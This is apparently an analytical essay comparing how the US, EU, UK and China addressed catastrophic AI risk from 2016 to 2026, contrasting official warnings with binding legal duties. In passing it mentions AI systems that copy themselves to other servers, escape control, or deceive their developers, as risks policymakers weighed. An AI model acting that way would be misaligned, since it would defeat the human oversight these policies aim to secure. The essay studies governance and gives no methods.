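The American government had considered the risk of losing control of AI before ChatGPT. In October 2016, NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, published the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. The plan called for research on "confinement strategies" that prevent the release of AI systems "while they are being evaluated". It only set goals for researchers and did not require developers to confine their systems.

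A fair test of the claim that governments neglected advanced AI risk before 2023 applies the same two measures to everything up to 31 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. Advisers wrote several of the most relevant documents, and their words do not commit a government, just as Yi Zeng's personal view did not commit China at the Security Council. These documents still count as weaker evidence, because a government that appoints advisers and publishes their findings has paid some attention to the subject.

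### An American argument for waiting

In 2016, the White House science office co-hosted five public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and received 161 responses to its request for comments. The report it published that October describes the extreme case more bluntly than most official texts of 2023. In this "intelligence explosion", AI designs ever better AI until machines are far ahead of people, who might be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst".

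The officials did not endorse this scenario, which they called dystopian and familiar from science fiction. They gave an argument for setting it aside:

1. General AI, meaning AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, is at least decades away.
2. In the near to medium term, the right policies are almost exactly the same whether or not the fears are justified.
3. The best preparation is to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already causes, and to fund research on longer-term capabilities.
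4. Long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should therefore have "little impact on current policy".

The argument depends mostly on its second step. That step was plausible in 2016, when the most impressive systems played Go and labelled photographs, and a rule about models that help design pathogens would not have applied to any existing system. But the two sets of policies overlap only partly, since an agency that removes bias from hiring software learns little about stopping a system that copies itself to another server.

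The first step was also less certain than it seemed. In a footnote, the officials said expert estimates for the arrival of general AI ranged from 2030, then only 14 years away, to centuries in the future. They also noted that recent progress had surprised experts. On one image-recognition test, the best system's error rate had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of 5%.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that had long warned about superhuman AI, nevertheless welcomed the White House report. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) calls it "very promising" and points to its recommendation on long-term research. A critic could quote the line about current policy and call the same report a dismissal. Both readings are accurate, so a coder should record separately that the White House named the risk and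 that it gave the risk low priority. President Obama also did both in an interview with *Wired* that month, when he said he had told his national security team not to worry as much yet about machines taking over the world.

NITRD's plan, published alongside the report, treats the problem as a technical one. It devotes a paragraph to software that rewrites itself and calls for research on four subjects: confinement, ways to check that a system still follows its designers' original goals, methods for inferring what users value, and values that a system cannot modify. AI safety researchers would recognise this list today. It takes up a few lines of a long document, but it is about as specific as anything a government published on loss of control before 2023.

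### Falling behind as the main danger

Five years later, the most prominent American document on AI was mainly about competition with China. Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise it and the president. The commission's *The Final Report*, published in March 2021, offers a strategy for "winning the artificial intelligence era". The summaries of its 16 chapters cover the military, intelligence agencies, talent, microchips and patents, and none of them mentions extinction or AI that escapes human control. The background chapter, *AI in Context*, does include an entry on general AI, and describes existing systems as having "narrow and deep competencies".

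NSCAI's commissioners worried most about using too little AI. Their *Draft Final Report*, circulated in January 2021, warned that delay would leave the next generation of Americans with outdated tools against a modern adversary. The commissioners also wanted rigorous testing, and accepted that badly designed autonomous weapons could increase the risk of military escalation.

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence did address one catastrophic risk from AI. It recommended that the US publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from other countries. Even a very simple AI system could cause a catastrophe if a fault in it started a nuclear war. The commissioners worried about giving machines too much authority, whereas the debate in 2023 focused more on how capable AI might become.

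Despite its caution, the commission ruled out American adherence to any binding international ban on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*.

### Deleted in committee

In 2017 the European Parliament came close to issuing an official warning about human survival. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, had proposed a draft resolution on robots on 31 May 2016. One recital said that within a few decades AI could surpass human intellect in a way that, without preparation, might threaten humanity's ability to control its own creation and perhaps "to ensure the survival of the species".

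In October, her colleagues proposed changes to that sentence. The amendments published by the European Parliament include one from Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas (later prime minister of Estonia) and Matthijs van Miltenburg to delete the whole recital. Axel Voss wanted to keep only the part about AI surpassing human intellect. Angel Dzhambazki wanted to keep the threat but say it could arise "at some future point". Even Delvaux proposed replacing "a few decades" with a vaguer long-term perspective. None of them gave a reason for their amendments.

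The committee had dropped the warning by January. Its final text, Delvaux's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), keeps only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. The full Parliament adopted that wording on 16 February in its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

Someone who read only the adopted resolution would probably find no mention of catastrophe, but the drafts show that members had read a warning about human survival and chose to remove it. They may have found it far-fetched, or merely out of place in a text about who pays when a robot injures someone.

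The European Parliament's final resolution kept some milder language. It considered it essential that people control intelligent machines "at all times", and asked the Commission to encourage research into long-term risks and opportunities. The resolution passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017). The Commission did not have to follow it, but had to give reasons if it refused.

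The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI raised longer-term concerns again in its ethics guidelines of April 2019. The experts placed them last among the critical concerns, but thought their potential impact justified regular assessment. In a footnote, they said that some people counted general AI and superintelligence among these concerns, while many others found them unrealistic. The AI law that the Commission proposed two years later included nothing on general AI or superintelligence.

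### Britain takes the risk "seriously"

Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly in September 2019 whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators" that would cull the human race. He was joking, but a language model scoring the speech might well classify the remark as a warning of extinction.

Two years later, in its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, the UK Government wrote that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes it would bring for the country and the world. Non-aligned here means pursuing goals that people do not want. The government acknowledged this danger without attributing it to experts or science fiction, and none of the American or European texts above goes quite so far.

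The plans that followed were modest and focused on studying the problem. One of the ten actions the strategy lists under governance was to coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks. Another was to work with the security services, the armed forces and leading researchers to understand "how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks".

The strategy was almost as cautious about regulation as Sunak's speech would be. In 2018 the government had agreed with the House of Lords that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". It now promised to review that position, admitting that some problems might fall between regulators. It set out three options: removing some existing burdens, keeping the approach based on existing regulators, or adding principles or rules that applied across sectors. The third could in theory have led to duties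 on the makers of general AI, but ministers never connected it to the risk they said they took seriously. In a July 2022 policy paper, the government instead asked regulators to focus on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones.

### Control as a Chinese principle

China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan in July 2017 to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan recognises that AI could disrupt employment, privacy and international relations, and it requires development to remain safe, reliable and controllable. Officials are to monitor risks to jobs in the near term and to social ethics in the long term, but the plan does not name superintelligence as a long-term risk.

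In 2019 an expert committee under China's science ministry published principles for governing AI that call for continuing research into the potential risks of more advanced systems. The committee's ethical norms of September 2021 go further and would give people the right to stop an AI system at any time, so that AI always stays under human control.

The stop button that Zhang Jun asked for at the Security Council in July 2023 was therefore already part of China's official position. This makes it less likely that ChatGPT or the extinction statement had suddenly alarmed Beijing. However, the norms are soft law, and they discuss stopping a system alongside a user's right to decline an AI service, so they apply as much to a customer-service bot as to a rogue superintelligence.

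### Old texts and new words

None of the passages above contains the terms "extinction" or "loss of control", so anyone who searches these documents for the vocabulary of 2023 will miss much of what is in them.

| Text | Its wording | What a search for "catastrophic", "extinction" or "loss of control" finds |
|---|---|---|
| White House report, 2016 | "extinct at worst" | Not this passage |
| American research plan, 2016 | "recursive self-improvement" | Only a footnote two pages earlier, citing a survey on "catastrophic AGI risk" |
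| European Parliament draft, 2016 | "the survival of the species" | Not this passage |
| UK strategy, 2021 | "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" | The action on "catastrophic risks", but not this passage |
| Chinese norms, 2021 | AI always under human control | Not this passage |

Newer legal terms are even less useful for judging earlier texts. Stanford researchers introduced "foundation model" only in August 2021, so its absence from a 2017 text is not significant. The European Parliament's resolution of that year discussed robots and proposed a definition of smart robots that required "at least a minor physical support". A chatbot would probably not have met that definition, although the resolution's discussion of long-term risks also covered AI.

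A keyword search can also return irrelevant documents. In Chinese technology policy, "safe and controllable" (安全可控) often describes equipment that a foreign supplier cannot spy through or switch off, and 安全 means both safety and security. A search for that phrase would therefore return many documents about routers and chips. The American commission's recommendation on nuclear weapons concerns a catastrophe but uses none of the usual words for one, so a search for those words would miss it.

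A longer list of search terms would help, but the quotations people already know would still be a biased sample. The British sentence about non-aligned AI is well known because people who worry about that risk have passed it around. A collection of such sentences makes governments look attentive, since nobody circulates the strategies that have nothing to quote. It is safer to choose the documents first, read them whole and record which ones don't mention the risk. Read whole, even the texts with good quotations say little about it. Of the 35 recitals in the European Parliament's resolution, one mentions AI surpassing people, and it no longer mentions any danger.

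### Duties at the end of 2022

Before 2023, only China had binding rules that governed AI services as such. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, cover the software that decides what people see in a news feed or search result and the software that assigns orders to delivery drivers. Providers must let users switch off personalised recommendations and may not use algorithms to charge some customers unfairly high prices. Providers of services that could sway or mobilise the public must also file their algorithms and carry out a security assessment, a duty that the 2023 measures on generative AI repeated.

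The second set of Chinese rules deals with deepfakes, termed "deep synthesis" in the official text. The authorities issued the rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Providers must check users' identities, label artificial content that might mislead people, and make customers obtain consent before altering somebody's face or voice. The definition includes software that writes text or conducts a dialogue, so the rules covered chatbots from the start. They did not take effect until 10 January 2023.

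The EU had only a bill, proposed by the Commission on 21 April 2021, that would have regulated AI according to its use. It would have banned social scoring by public authorities, for example, and set fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover. It did not mention general-purpose models, so the developer of one might have had no duties even if another company built a high-risk product on it. In November 2021 the member states discussed a compromise stating explicitly that offering a general-purpose system would not by itself bring it within the law. They did not drop that provision until their version of December 2022.

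The Commission's bill would have required that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Although this sounds like a safeguard against loss of control, it applied to systems based on their intended use, not their capabilities. It would have covered hiring software, but not an experimental model that could deceive its developers, unless somebody intended the model for a high-risk use.

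Neither Britain nor the US imposed comparable national duties on AI developers. General laws on data protection, discrimination and product safety applied to AI in both countries, as the UK Government pointed out in its strategy. In November 2020 the Trump administration instructed American agencies to avoid rules that needlessly hampered AI innovation. The Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, was voluntary.

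### Was any duty aimed at catastrophe?

Two laws in force before 2023 were binding, concerned AI and had a security purpose. Since January 2022 Britain's National Security and Investment Act has required buyers of certain AI companies to notify the government and wait for approval. The strategy's passage on AI risk and safety mentions the Act as a way to deal with a small number of "potentially concerning actors". But the Act controls who owns an AI company, and it did not limit what an approved owner could build.

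The American export controls of 7 October 2022 are harder to classify. They required exporters to get a licence before sending the most advanced AI chips to China, with performance thresholds determining which chips were covered. Their purpose was to keep the chips from a rival, and officials justified them partly by China's use of advanced computing to develop weapons of mass destruction. The controls have some claim to be targeted because they were binding, had a trigger based on computing power and responded to a stated concern about such weapons. But they placed no duty on an American company that trained a dangerous model at home, even if that model escaped.

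| | Clearest official statement before 2023 | AI duties on developers or providers at the end of 2022 | Any aimed at catastrophic abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Takes the risk of non-aligned general AI seriously (2021) | None | No |
| EU | AI could surpass human intellect, with the warning removed (2017) | None in force; a bill based on uses | No |
| China | AI must always stay under human control (2021) | Recommendation rules in force; deepfake rules issued | No |
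| US | Describes possible extinction, but gives it little weight in policy (2016) | None; chip controls bind exporters | No |

Governments had said little about catastrophic AI risk before 2023, but they had not ignored it entirely, so the claim that they neglected it holds only in a weaker form. Whether they had neglected it in law depends on which duties count. China had imposed binding duties concerning AI, and the EU had begun to do so. But none of the four governments had imposed duties specifically concerning models that could cause a catastrophe, including the UK, which had written a year earlier that it took the risk seriously.

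## How the choice of measure changes the explanation of neglect

In September 2021 the British government wrote that it took the risk of non-aligned AI seriously, but it put no duty on anyone who might build such a system. Britain was paying attention if we judge by official statements, which leaves little to explain, but it was neglecting the risk if we judge by legal obligations. Ignorance can't explain that neglect, because ministers had acknowledged the danger in writing. For all four governments, the two measures lead to quite different explanations of why so little happened before 2023.

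### Four measures at three dates

The table below has one column for speech and three for law. The speech column records whether a senior official, or a document issued in the government's name, had ever named extinction or loss of control by that date. A "yes" stays in place even if the warning is later withdrawn, as in the US, where Trump revoked the order in which Biden had named the evasion of human control. The law columns count only duties that still stood on the date and applied to those who develop or offer AI. A question mark means a reasonable person might fill in the cell differently.

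| Date | Government | Named extinction or loss of control | Any AI-specific duty in force | Targeted duty adopted | Targeted duty in force and enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | UK | Yes? | No | No | No |
| | EU | No? | No | No | No |
| | China | No? | Yes | No | No |
| | US | Yes? | No | No | No |
| End of 2023 | UK | Yes | No | No | No |
| | EU | Yes | No | No? | No |
| | China | Yes? | Yes | No? | No? |
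| | US | Yes | No | Yes? | No |
| Early December 2026 | UK | Yes | No? | No? | No |
| | EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | China | Yes | Yes | No? | No? |
| | US (federal) | Yes | No? | No? | No? |

All four speech cells for 2022 are doubtful. The British strategy described AI with the wrong goals, which is a cause of losing control, but didn't mention loss of control by name. The 2016 White House report used the word "extinct" in a scenario that it set aside. It gets a "yes" because the column records whether officials named the danger, not whether they believed in it. The European Parliament in 2017 and the Chinese norms of 2021 both insisted that people must stay in control, but neither named the loss of control as a danger. A lenient coder would give those two a "yes" as well, and then the column would be the same for all four governments at every date.

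China's "yes" for 2023 is based on its ambassador's call for a pause button and its signing of the Bletchley Declaration. Its later "yes" has stronger support because an official framework now explicitly mentions loss of control.

The doubtful cells in the law column for the end of 2023 depend on what counts as adopting a duty. The EU had not adopted one, because its negotiators had reached a deal but neither Parliament nor the Council had voted on it. Biden had signed an order under which the Commerce Department "shall require" reports from companies. Commerce had no choice in the matter, so the US seems to have adopted a duty, although no company had to report until January. Someone who regards an instruction to an agency as merely a plan would leave the whole column empty for 2023.

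China's doubtful cells come from its trial rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023. The rules cover some highly autonomous systems, and autonomy is relevant to loss of control, but they do not single out dangerous general-purpose models.

In Britain, ministers have powers to bring chatbots under rules on illegal content, but these powers don't bind developers until ministers use them to make rules. The amendment to the cyber security bill is in a similar position. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates it to 19 October 2026 and reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry are to follow. Developers might therefore wait some time, even after the bill passes, to learn what they have to do.

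The US cells for 2026 matter most. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that state law supplies many of the country's binding AI rules, and California's SB 53 is clearly targeted. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, with civil penalties for breaches. Counting state law would give the US a "yes" in every column, tying it with the EU. This comparison excludes state law because it covers only how the federal government treated the risk.

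Two other choices keep US measures out of the table. Leaving out duties on exporters removes the chip controls of October 2022, which would otherwise be the only entry in the last two columns for that year. Biden's reporting duty applied from January 2024 to January 2025, so it falls between two of the table's dates. A row for the end of 2024 would show the US alone in the last column.

### How the ranking moves

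At the end of 2022, the UK and the US lead on official warnings and China leads on binding duties. A year later, all four are tied on warnings. Only China has any AI-specific duty in force, and only the US has adopted a targeted one. By December 2026, the EU leads or ties for the lead on every measure. The UK does not lead on any legal measure at any of these dates.

Each of the four can honestly be ranked first, or joint first, for 2023, depending on the measure. Judging by whether leaders read out the extinction statement puts the UK and the EU on top. Counting any duty in force favours China, and counting adopted targeted duties favours the US. Disagreements about who "took AI risk most seriously" that year are therefore often disagreements about which measure to use.

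The totals matter more for explaining neglect. The number of governments with a "yes" on speech rises from two at the end of 2022 to four a year later, and stays there. The number with a "yes" on enforceable targeted duties is zero at both dates and later rises to one. Someone who measures speech is explaining a sudden change in 2023 and will look for an event, such as the release of ChatGPT. Someone who measures duties is explaining a long absence, with one exception, and will look for a condition that existed in 2019 and mostly still does. People who use different measures often disagree about causes because they are explaining different things.

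### The argument from speech

The case for ignorance or disbelief as the cause of earlier neglect goes roughly like this:

1. Before 2023 governments said almost nothing about catastrophic AI risk.
2. In the spring of 2023 scientists and company heads of the highest standing warned of it in public.
3. Within months governments were repeating the warning.
4. Nothing else changed in those months that could explain this.
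5. So what governments had lacked before was knowledge of the risk, or a reason to find it credible.

Governments had said very little about the risk from advanced AI, but the exceptions show that at least some officials knew about it. White House officials could describe an intelligence explosion in 2016, and members of the European Parliament read a warning about the survival of the species and removed it. Officials seem to have lacked a reason to treat the idea as more than science fiction, and several hundred signatures from eminent people could have given them one.

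Von der Leyen and Sunak both read out the experts' one-sentence statement word for word and mentioned who had signed it, which is unusually direct evidence that the experts influenced what leaders said. But a leader who had already decided to talk about AI would also choose the best-known quotation, and Sunak may have done this. Britain's taskforce on advanced models began work in April 2023, a month before the statement, and Schuett and colleagues date the British shift towards frontier AI to early that year.

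The weak point is the claim that nothing else changed. ChatGPT also brought public curiosity, press coverage, lobbying and a new industry worth competing for. A prime minister might have talked about AI in 2023 mainly because voters were talking about it. The launch of ChatGPT could then have caused both the experts' warnings and the governments' speeches, without either causing the other.

The argument fits China badly. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 24 October 2023 that China had seen no robust debate about existential risk and that very few people there had signed the May statement (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Yet China's ambassador had asked for a pause button in July, in line with the Chinese norms of 2021.

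Only a narrower claim still holds, that a gain in credibility probably helped British and EU leaders say things in 2023 that would have sounded odd in 2019. We cannot infer from this why they had no binding law.

### The argument from obligation

The rival argument starts from what governments did once they were aware:

1. By the end of 2023 all four governments knew of the risk and had signed a warning about it.
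2. None of them then had an enforceable targeted duty on developers, and three years later only the EU has one.
3. If lack of awareness had been the main obstacle, most of them would have imposed such duties once it was gone.
4. So awareness was not the main obstacle.
5. The obstacle must have been cost, fear for competitiveness or a lack of legal capacity.
6. Those obstacles also existed before 2023, so they explain the earlier neglect.

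The obvious objection to the third step, that laws take longer to produce than speeches, was very strong at the end of 2023 but has weakened since. Sunak had given his speech only about nine weeks earlier, and no democracy passes a serious technology law in nine weeks. More than 37 months have now passed since that speech, whereas the EU took under 23 months to get from von der Leyen's speech to duties that bound developers.

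That comparison is a little unfair to Britain, because the EU already had a bill in progress. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, told the same Lords committee that the EU's law was almost ready when ChatGPT appeared. The duties on models took 51 months to take effect from the Commission's proposal in April 2021. At that speed, a British bill introduced on the day of Sunak's speech would not bind anybody until January 2028. So the lag may still excuse Britain for having no law in force, but it doesn't excuse having no bill.

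The argument from obligation also works less well for the EU than for Britain, although it is supposed to cover both. The EU already had a bill open when attention turned to general-purpose models, and a targeted duty followed despite objections from three large member states. Awareness may well have been the main thing missing there.

China had the legal capacity to regulate AI. The Cyberspace Administration took just over four months to get from a draft on generative AI to rules in force. Cost is a more plausible explanation for neglect, because officials softened the draft after companies objected. But Triolo described Chinese companies as more worried about getting advanced chips than about regulation, and he traced the rules' focus on content to the government's own priorities. The regulator imposed real burdens for purposes that had little to do with catastrophe. Other priorities therefore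 seem to be the right explanation for China, although they are missing from the list in the fifth step.

Triolo also said that the term "frontier AI" was hardly part of the Chinese discussion and that regulators thought in terms of generative AI. If so, the people writing the rules may have lacked the concept that a targeted duty needs. That is a kind of unawareness, and it could exist in the internet regulator even though the foreign ministry knew about the issue of control, which China's ambassador had raised in New York three months earlier.

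Some duties also arise as by-products of other aims. Triolo thought national security was driving the American effort, and Biden's reporting duty did rest on a defence statute. Bradford defended the EU's law to the Lords as a protection for fundamental rights and democracy. Even where a targeted duty exists, fear of catastrophe may be only one of its causes, and perhaps not the main one, which makes it harder to say what awareness of the risk achieves.

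### Do officials' own reasons settle it?

British ministers have given the clearest evidence that governments weigh what they might lose by regulating. In his December interview, Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a frontier AI law because it might mean losing access to the best models. According to Constantin, Reynolds also said that having rules but no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Ignorance can't explain his decision, because a week earlier the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told MPs that AI had reached a tipping point. In October the head of MI5, the domestic security service, had also described rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

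This evidence is itself official speech, and the argument from obligation starts from a distrust of official speech. Ministers rarely admit to laziness or capture by an industry, and "we would lose access" is a respectable reason to give an interviewer. The remark is still better evidence than most, because it is unpopular with the people who had just asked for a law.

Legal capacity is a weaker explanation than it sounds. Most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction, but most are also outside the EU's territory, and the EU still binds them. Britain lacks a market large enough to make the threat of exclusion effective. The US has jurisdiction over the leading companies because they are based there, yet it has no federal statute on the subject. Distance from the developers therefore cannot be the common reason that three of the governments have no targeted duty.

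It is also doubtful that regulation harms competitiveness, though the fear that it does may be strong. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University told the Lords that China was regulating AI fairly well, which suggested to him that regulation need not harm innovation. Bradford attributed very little of Europe's lag behind the US to its digital rules. But a minister who overestimates the harm will be just as reluctant to regulate as one who judges it correctly. If exaggerated fear is the obstacle, then ignorance is again part of the explanation, though it is ignorance about regulation rather than about AI.

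### What four cases can show

The governments differ in too many ways for the table to isolate a cause. Al-Maamari (2025), in *Between Innovation and Oversight*, compares the same four and warns that cultural, political and economic differences limit direct comparison. Only the EU has an enforceable targeted duty, so any other feature unique to the EU will appear to explain it, such as its open bill, its large market with few leading developers, or its practice of writing digital law for other countries.

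A small calculation shows how easily this happens. Suppose that ten yes-or-no differences between the governments have no effect at all, and that a coin toss settles each one for each government. Four tosses can come out in 16 ways, and two of those match the outcome perfectly, one directly and one in reverse. The chance that a given difference matches is therefore 1/8, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is

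1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.74.

So a perfect match is more likely than not to occur by chance, and anyone who knows the four governments well can think of more than ten differences between them.

Comparisons within one country are more useful because they hold more things constant. The best one is of the United States between 2024 and 2026. The statutes and most of the companies stayed the same, and officials talked about superintelligence more than before, yet the federal reporting duty ended when the presidency changed hands. This is good evidence that awareness isn't enough to produce obligations, though it doesn't show that awareness is unnecessary.

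This distinction undermines the argument's last step, which infers the cause of neglect before 2023 from the obstacles that remained afterwards. Suppose that in 2016 American officials were unconvinced of the risk and would also have balked at the cost of regulating it. Either obstacle was enough to prevent a law, so removing only one would not have produced one, and there is no good answer to which was the main obstacle. The events of 2023 revealed the second obstacle but did not show that the first had never mattered.

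Britain in 2021 is the closest case to a test, because ministers were aware of the risk, apparently convinced of it, and still did not legislate. But the strategy described the risk as "long term". Ministers who think a danger is decades away may see no harm in waiting, even if they fully believe in it. Lack of urgency is different from both disbelief and fear of the cost, and neither argument accounts for it.

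### Warnings as precursor, substitute or neither

Both arguments depend on an assumption about how official speech relates to law. At least three assumptions are possible, and they lead to different expectations for the years after 2023.

| Account | What it predicts for 2023–2026 | Best fit | Worst fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech is a precursor of law | Governments that warned go on to impose duties, and the duties match the warnings | EU | UK |
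| Speech is a substitute for law | Warnings grow while duties stall, and officials offer softer measures instead | UK since 2024 | EU |
| The two are unconnected | Duties follow older priorities, whatever officials say | China | US in 2023 |

On the first account, a warning puts a danger on the agenda and makes it awkward to do nothing later. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues that stories about AI's future can enter policymaking and narrow the options officials consider. It compares manifestos from MIRI, a non-profit that warns about superhuman AI; Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants faster progress; and a research group concerned with present harms. It also cites a study of Chinese, American, French and German policy documents that found a lock-in effect, in which investments have to produce returns and promises have to be kept.

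This mechanism is plausible, but three manifestos are evidence of what people argued, not of what any government did. Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe the EU's AI Act as focused on present harms instead of speculative ones. That description fits the 2021 proposal well, but it fits the final Act less well because the Act includes duties on systemic risk.

The EU looks like the clearest case of warnings leading to binding law, since wording from the Bletchley Declaration reached the Act's recitals and binding duties followed. But Parliament had already voted for the central measure, duties on foundation models, in June 2023, three months before von der Leyen's address. Her warning may have helped to keep those duties in the bill when France, Germany and Italy opposed them in November, but this is a guess.

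The idea that speech can replace action is much older than the debate about AI. In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the American political scientist Murray Edelman argued that a large, unorganised public often gets reassurance from politics while well-organised groups get the tangible benefits, and that the public stops asking once it is reassured. The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson described a different mechanism in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989). An organisation that cannot satisfy all the demands it faces may meet some with talk, others with decisions and others with action, without anyone necessarily lying. Talking in favour of a demand makes it easier to act against it, because the people who made the demand have received something.

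British policy since 2024 fits Brunsson's account rather well. The government dropped its promised AI bill and, a few months later, announced the age of superintelligence. In September 2026, Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quoted a spokesperson saying that "we should not assume" the existing framework would always be enough. A week later, in a letter to the Commons committee's chair, Narayan (2026) promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Neither statement obliged anyone to act. Breese described a government presenting itself as a global leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far the rules should go.

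Two facts count against reading the British speeches purely as a substitute for law. The testing institute has a substantial budget and finds real flaws, which is more than the government would need just to reassure people. Ministers also tabled the October amendment. If it passes and regulations follow in 2027, the earlier speeches will look like a precursor to law, though with a long delay. If it is dropped and the speeches continue, the substitute reading will have proved correct. The evidence so far is consistent with either reading.

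Edelman's argument also challenges the view that binding law is the better measure, because many of his examples of empty reassurance were statutes that calmed the public and then did little. Bradford similarly told the Lords that the EU's data protection law had underdelivered because of weak enforcement, and that governments lose credibility when they don't enforce their rules. The last column of the table shows whether a duty is enforceable, not whether it has been enforced. The EU's duties for general-purpose models are enforceable, but by early December 2026 it had not fined any developer under them.

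Finally, speech and law may have little to do with each other, because different people produce them for different reasons. China fits this explanation best. Its diplomats spoke to other countries about controlling AI, while its internet regulator wrote content rules for companies in China, under priorities that predate ChatGPT. Triolo suspected that even the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which the regulator published, was largely the work of the science and foreign ministries.

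Biden's order is hard to reconcile with this account, because it named the evasion of human control and required reports about the models that might be capable of it. However, earlier American statements had given little indication of what the order would contain. Six days before Biden signed it, MacCarthy expected it to focus on assessing risks, transparency and avoiding bias, and described the American approach beyond existing law as voluntary. Although he was well informed, he did not predict the order's one binding demand on developers.

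Since 2025 the American record has not fitted any of the three neatly. In *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, Cameron (2026) treated the June order's voluntary review of new models as a large change, and it was a large change in tone. But ten days later the administration forced Anthropic to suspend two models, and by September it was praising cooperation over regulation. This reverses Brunsson's pattern, since the talk was permissive while one of the actions was unusually harsh.

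The three accounts become useful when they make predictions about one government over time that could prove wrong, as they now do about the British amendment. Applying each account only to the government it fits would make all three seem correct, but they would then predict nothing.

### Choosing a measure

Speech is a better measure than law of how much attention a government gave to catastrophic risk, because a government can pay close attention and still decide against a law. Measuring speech suits questions such as why the subject became respectable in 2023, or whether officials had considered it before. Once every government has mentioned the risk, as all of them had by the end of that year, only the amount and seriousness of what they say can distinguish them.

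Willingness to bear costs should be measured by the targeted duties a government adopted, with some attention to who objected. The EU's duties are good evidence because three large member states and several companies fought them. A duty that costs nobody anything shows very little, as does one adopted for another reason, even if it reduces the risk. The date of adoption matters more than the date of application, since politicians take most of the political risk when they vote. The measure should also include public spending, which improves Britain's position because its £100 million for a safety taskforce counts as a cost, although taxpayers bore it rather than developers.

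Protection achieved is the hardest to measure and needs nearly the opposite rules. Motives are irrelevant, so unintended benefits count in full, as when a general cybersecurity law stops the theft of a dangerous model. California's statute counts as protection for Americans regardless of the federal government's view of it. The British institute's findings count if developers fix the flaws it reports, whether or not the law requires them to. A legal duty counts only as far as it changes what developers do, so one that has been adopted but does not yet apply counts for almost nothing.

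A proper measure of protection would therefore record which dangerous abilities testers found, what companies changed as a result and how many incidents still happened. Governments keep much of this information confidential or never collect it. Enforceable targeted duties are the best available proxy, but they will overstate protection where the law is good only on paper and understate it where developers cooperate voluntarily.
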